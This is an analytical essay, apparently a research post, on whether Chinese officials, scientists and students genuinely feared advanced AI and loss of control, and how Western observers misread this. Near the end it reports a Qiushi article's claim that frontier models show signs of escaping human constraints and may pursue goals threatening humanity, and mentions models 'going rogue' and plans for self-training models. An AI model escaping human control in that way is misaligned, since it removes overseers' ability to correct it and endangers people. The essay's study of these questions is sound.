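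### Few statements, and cautious ones

Perhaps Western readers noticed little because Chinese discussion of AI risk was limited. Ding thought in 2023 that discussion of AGI and long-term safety was less "robust and deep" in China than in Western countries. He and his colleagues had looked at about 20 large language models, and about half came with a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of those sections were about bias, fairness and toxic content, and AGI was largely absent.

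State media showed even less concern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a study by Van Noort that found Chinese state-aligned outlets consistently emphasised national pride and optimism about AI, while risk was "almost entirely absent". Xinhua followed this usual practice when it left the clause on superintelligence out of its English report on the Beijing principles.

The statements were often brief, sometimes only a sentence or a clause. As late as September 2024, Colville (2024) wrote in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, an interview with Matt Sheehan, that Chinese attitudes "may be at a turning point". General readers could hardly have been expected to see a turning point in 2019 when someone who covered the subject professionally saw only a possible one five years later.

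People who thought before 2023 that fear of advanced AI was uncommon in China were roughly right, but it was a mistake to assume that nobody there held it or that people in power would never come to share it. Western scientists who feared superintelligence were also a minority, but Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk drew attention to them.

A scarcity of Chinese statements cannot excuse the reporters who wrote about the extinction statement. The list of signatories they worked from had three Chinese scientists among its first 13 names.

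### Specialists and general readers

Specialists did notice the statements. Ding gave a whole issue of the ChinAI newsletter to Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence in 2018, and Tse spoke about Chinese views of AGI to an audience of AI safety researchers in January 2019. Both also spoke at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members give a good deal of attention to AI risk. Ding drew on more than 70 issues of the newsletter for his talk in London in 2019, and Tse explained how China's government and technology industry thought about different kinds of AI risk.

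80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream* (2020) is an interview of more than an hour on a podcast popular with the same audience. Its contents list has a part called "How do prominent Chinese figures think about AI?" that lasts less than three minutes. The subject may have come up again in the discussion of coordination with China, but it was clearly not the main topic, even for listeners who worried about AI.

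Even specialists who knew the texts were unsure about them. Sheehan, for example, could not tell for years how far the concern extended. Most general readers had not seen the warnings.

Drexel and Kelley were somewhere between these groups. They wrote for Foreign Affairs, whose readers include many officials but few people who would have checked ChinAI. Their article came out on the same day as the extinction statement, so they could not have discussed its signatories. By August, Drexel knew of earlier Chinese warnings but doubted their influence. The article gave his conclusion about China without mentioning those warnings.

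Specialist knowledge sometimes reached a wider public, but slowly. In October 2023, Concordia AI released a report of about 160 pages on AI safety in China. Its *State of AI Safety in China* later listed Politico and Sixth Tone among the media that had covered the work, and noted that Ding had recommended it. Sixth Tone is based in Shanghai and Ding's newsletter is for people who follow Chinese AI, so only Politico was likely to reach many readers new to the subject.

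The gap remained in the summer of 2025, when two writers described Western opinion in nearly opposite ways. On 30 July, Alex Colville of the China Media Project wrote that Western AI policy researchers and developers increasingly believed that China's views on safety were converging with their own. Colville thought they were too optimistic. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, published in Time on 13 August, Tse (2025) complained that the belief that "China doesn't care about AI safety" pervaded American policy and technology circles. Both may have been right about the people they had in mind.

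### Later testimony

Tse is one of several experts who have since said that outsiders misjudged or ignored Chinese concern. Their accounts are useful because they talk regularly to people on both sides. But most of them also want the two countries to cooperate, which gives them a reason to conclude that Western readers have underestimated Chinese concern, since that would make cooperation look more promising.

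Kwan Yee Ng recalls influential people saying in 2023 that China did not care about the risks, and the published record, including the Foreign Affairs article, matches that memory. The introduction to the Carnegie Council's podcast with Ng says that AI safety is much more advanced in China "than is generally appreciated". The host evidently expected his listeners to know little about it, since he began by asking Ng what would most surprise a largely Western audience.

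Tse's article is weaker evidence about the years before 2024 than it may appear. In the opening paragraphs, Tse quotes the belief that China doesn't care as a slogan, without naming anyone who held it. Nearly all the evidence Tse gives there against the belief is from 2025: a Politburo session in April, an emergency plan that lists AI safety next to pandemics, and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke Chinese rules. Someone could accept all of this and still think the belief was reasonable in 2019.

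By 2025 Concordia AI had been publishing in English for two years, AI risk was a familiar subject, and Chinese statements about it were more numerous and more official. Lack of translation, poor timing and the scarcity of statements had therefore become much weaker explanations. If the belief was still as common as Tse says, distrust, rivalry or inattention must have sustained it.

Xiao Qian writes that people "often" overlook China's openness to dialogue on AI safety, and blames rivalry. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy posted the paper, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), before a planned visit by Trump. Xiao says that international discussion concentrates on capabilities, chips and infrastructure, while Chinese and American experts continue to meet in private to discuss loss of control and other dangers. Xiao concedes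 that these meetings "may not attract headlines", and Western readers can hardly be blamed for that. Xiao is also describing openness to talks, which a government can have for diplomatic reasons without much fear of AI.

Sheehan is the most useful of these sources because he reports his own uncertainty and does not accuse others of ignorance. He is not neutral about engagement, though. A July 2026 commentary from his institution (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that contact between the two countries can make each more aware of the safety practices "employed (or not employed)" in the other. The phrase in brackets allows that a closer look at China may find less safety work than the statements suggest.

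## Whether the statements showed real concern

Readers were wrong to discount the warnings of scientists like Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, but at least until 2023 they had good reason to discount Xi's phrase about controllable AI. The ministries are harder to judge, because official bodies began writing about loss of control while regulators kept enforcing rules about content.

Even a government that sincerely fears losing control of AI may act much like one that doesn't, if it fears falling behind even more.

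### Why a sceptic would discount them

The people who called for human control gave up very little by doing so. The Beijing principles and the 2021 norms could not force any laboratory to delay a model, and the rules that companies did have to obey were mostly about content.

The party also has a saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." According to Sheehan, Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote it when they discuss AI. Someone who believes it can sincerely sign a warning about AI and still oppose anything that would slow a Chinese laboratory, because they think a technologically weak China would be less safe.

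Sceptics also doubt that Chinese officials and Western researchers mean the same thing by safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety, or *anquan*, that proposed a system for testing models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project was not persuaded. Ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to the internet regulator's *anquan* standards of March 2025, which put violations of socialist values first. Colville thought those standards probably showed fairly well what the companies meant by *anquan* in the pledge.

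Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes, along with government initiatives. When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model denied that there had been any such process.

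The chatbots' answers suggest that Chinese developers can make a model meet an awkward requirement when the state insists on it. If the state has not insisted on tests for loss of control, a sceptic may fairly infer that it cares less about that risk than about censorship. But a few prompts cannot show how these companies test for loss of control, and a company that censors its chatbot may also worry about the risk.

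Puel (2026) argues more broadly, in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, that China's race to develop AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. This suggests that officials would deal with threats to the party's rule first, though the party could still worry about runaway machines, which would escape its control too.

### Why someone might believe them

Zeng, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke about AI risk repeatedly over several years and to different audiences, which is more than they needed to do for appearances.

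The demand for human control also moved to a higher level of government, from a ministry's advisory committee to Xi's own initiative. The version in Xi's initiative was less detailed, so anyone who finds the move encouraging has to assume that later laws, standards or tests will restore the detail.

China's lack of a binding rule against loss of control of AI in 2023 is weak evidence that its officials' concern was insincere. Britain had no such rule either when it hosted the Bletchley summit, and few people concluded that British officials were pretending to worry. If China still had no rule after years of official statements, that would be stronger evidence.

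Both sides could therefore have made predictions in 2023. Nobody seems to have written any down, so the ones below are reconstructions.

| Speakers | If the statements were for show | If the speakers were worried |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | They speak mainly to foreigners and do little research on the danger | They keep warning audiences at home and work on the problem |
| Ministries and expert bodies | They regulate content and send delegates abroad | They have Chinese models tested for loss of control |
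| Party leaders | They repeat the old phrases | They name the danger and accept some cost to growth |

### What the scientists did next

In March 2024 the group that had met at Ditchley met again in Beijing for its second dialogue. Yao and other Chinese scientists signed a statement on red lines that developers of advanced AI should not cross. So did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI start-ups. Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

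Chinese researchers were also publishing more technical work on alignment and related problems. Sheehan found that much of it came from top universities and relatively little from the leading AI companies, unlike in the United States. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab was among the most productive groups. At Shanghai's World AI Conference that July, its director, Zhou Bowen, joined Yao in arguing that researchers urgently needed to shift effort towards safety. Gao Wen made his remark that AGI was a distant possibility at the same conference, so the senior scientists were not repeating an agreed position.

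Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, judged in 2025 that the leading Chinese experts on catastrophic risk "appear genuinely concerned". The subject also reached a large domestic audience. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

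All this closely matches what we would expect from worried scientists. The Chinese scientists could have gone further by refusing to work on advanced AI, but few Western scientists who signed the same warnings did that either.

The companies' concern is more doubtful. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Gao and his co-authors expected recursive self-improvement to end in catastrophe. Zhipu may mean something less extreme, but what it signed in 2024 evidently did not deter it from wanting a self-training model.

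### What their students thought

Most students at the scientists' own universities did not share these fears. Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students from 18 to 20 April 2024 at Tsinghua, where Yao teaches, and Peking University, where Gao was a dean (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024).

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.49% |
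| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.03% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32% | 63.71% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.68% | 60.7% |

The remaining students were neutral or unsure. When Corvino and Li asked about likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. AI also came last in an earlier survey of American adults, so the ranking is not unique to China. Americans may still have been more worried overall. In a YouGov poll with similar wording, 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction.

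In another question, the students ranked the risks of AI by how much each concerned them. Existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Most students were not afraid of extinction, but a fair number of those who were ranked it first.

The 17 percent is far below the 68 percent in Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey who said that strong AI posed an existential risk, but the samples and questions differ. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general rather than strong AI. They also asked how worried students were but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement, which makes it harder to tell students who thought the danger unreal from those who did not worry about it.

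The students received a small payment through their WeChat accounts, so some may have hesitated to contradict the government on regulation or on cooperation with the United States. They had less reason to hide a view about extinction. The students also do not represent the Chinese public.

These results support one of Drexel and Kelley's premises, that Chinese people are unusually optimistic about AI. They fit less well with the idea that the public makes no demands about risk, since the same students overwhelmingly wanted regulation.

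### What the ministries and expert bodies did

The 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework showed growing concern about loss of control. Someone who thought Xi's initiative reflected real concern would have hoped to see this kind of detail follow it, and it came from a body that writes standards for Chinese companies.

But the framework is guidance, and the regulator's content standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025, have more force. According to the China Media Project, a company must file a model with the regulator and meet those standards before it can legally launch it in China.

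In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. They described the association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, and its leading figures include Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

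Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government at home. It does not test models itself, but some of its members test for risks ranging from output that might harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these tests were. As of June 2025, they wrote, the association had not led to substantial domestic safety policy, particularly on rigorous testing of advanced Chinese models.

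They thought the government backed the association mostly because China wanted a part in global discussions. Sceptics explain China's signature at Bletchley in a similar way, and the association's launch in Paris fits that explanation. However, the association concentrates on catastrophic risks. Several newer institutes elsewhere have similar networks of existing bodies, but many have turned to privacy, bias and other immediate harms. A government that only wanted to take part in global discussions could have chosen those safer subjects.

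Official talk of AI risk has also grown because of worry about job losses, which has little to do with fear of runaway machines. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes a sharp rise over the past two years in Chinese fears that AI will displace workers, and these fears seem to extend to senior party officials. Part of the increase in mentions of AI risk in Chinese documents is therefore about unemployment.

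### What the party's leaders did

In July 2024 the party plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan*, but the official commentaries suggest different concerns. An explainer published with the decision named risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, nearly the same list as in the State Council's 2017 plan. A follow-up article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models that are safe and controllable. Sheehan concluded that the party planned to act, but that outsiders could not yet say which risks it would act against.

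The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated, that Xi told officials AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system. This passage takes up about a tenth of the account in English, compared with 35 words in a thousand in 2018, and includes measures that the 2018 sentence did not mention. Most of the rest is about chips, software, data, talent and industry, and Xi again gave no example of a risk.

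Xi was a little more specific at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked how people were "to get along with thinking machines". In the Chinese text, he called for AI to always remain under human control and said that the faster the technology advanced, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control had to improve. The word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), can also describe any situation that gets out of hand. Even so, he was naming a danger he had only implied in 2018 and 2023.

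He did not suggest that China should develop AI more slowly. Much of the speech was about open-source technology, growth and help for developing countries, and he asked countries to stop defining national security too broadly in AI. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, whereas China's ambassador, speaking at the UN Security Council in 2023, had compared it to a wild horse.

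Chinese concern faced a harder test in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in an essay for AI companies to slow down. He also wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese developers who train models on the outputs of American ones. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

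*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that this was mostly a response to what Amodei wrote about China. State media seem to support this. In the Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts as saying that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. But *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published there two days earlier, argued that winning a race would not make the shared risks less real. The newspaper was attacking American motives without denying the danger.

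Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and the feasibility of a slowdown, but not flat rejection. Some influential Chinese policy experts told them privately that they were increasingly worried about advanced AI and interested in slowing its development. These conversations are useful but impossible to check. Sheehan and Zhuang also say that the wider community is not embracing a slowdown.

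The strongest wording came on 16 November, in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. An article signed Qing Yuan said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that the article may reflect only the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), the term translated as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The journal's website published the passage again on 27 November, so its editors were at least comfortable with it.

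The remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wanted monitoring, early warnings and red lines, but also room for industry to experiment, and said countries should begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is an odd place to start if human survival is at stake, but Qing Yuan argued that rivals need to build trust on easy subjects first.

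The party's journals do not all take this view. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in the party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that panic about machines replacing humans came from a poor understanding of the technology. Yang described AI as a production tool with no consciousness or values of its own, and worried that misconceptions about it could lead to strategic misjudgements. The leadership evidently tolerates both positions, which suggests that warnings about extinction are allowed but are not yet party doctrine.

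Xi has also raised AI risks with Trump. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump to coordinate more closely on AI's security risks and to keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day the American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

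In these later texts, "super intelligence" may just mean AI. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence", and Xinhua is probably doing so when it reports that Trump wants to cooperate on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

As long as Washington resists binding rules, Xi can ask for them without having to follow any, so his requests are weak evidence of concern. The incident channel will provide better evidence if China uses it to report failures of its own models. So far, China's leaders have named the danger more clearly than before, as worried people would, but they have shown little sign of accepting slower growth to avoid it. The same could be said of the American government, so this is not evidence that China is unusually reckless.

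### How much this shows about earlier years

Xi's 2026 speech does not show what he feared in 2018. ChatGPT came out between the two, and according to Sheehan, Chinese discussion of AI safety began to grow rapidly in the months after its release. By summer 2026, news of AI models "going rogue" had been appearing for months. Leaders who had never thought about loss of control could have begun to worry then, as many people elsewhere did.

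Foreign influence also makes it harder to tell when official concern began. Singer and colleagues argue that prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the extinction statement. If this is right, some of the later official concern resulted from the 2023 statements, so it is not evidence that officials were already concerned when scientists signed them.

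Chinese AI policy also changes for reasons unrelated to concern about AI risk. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, since 2017, the leadership has shifted between prioritizing control and growth depending on how strong it thought China's technology and economy were. It may therefore have tightened rules when it felt confident and loosened them when it worried about falling behind.

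Hindsight can mislead sceptics in the same way. Colville's examples of chatbots and content standards are from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the CESI researchers meant by their warning in 2018.

The evidence from before ChatGPT avoids most of these problems. It includes BAAI's clause on superintelligence, the Peking University paper and the position paper that China submitted in Geneva in November 2022. Someone who had read all of it that month could have concluded that several well-placed scientists were worried about advanced AI, that Chinese diplomats were willing to ask for human control, and that the views of the top leaders were unknown. Nothing in those texts justified assuming that the leaders would dismiss the danger if the scientists raised it.
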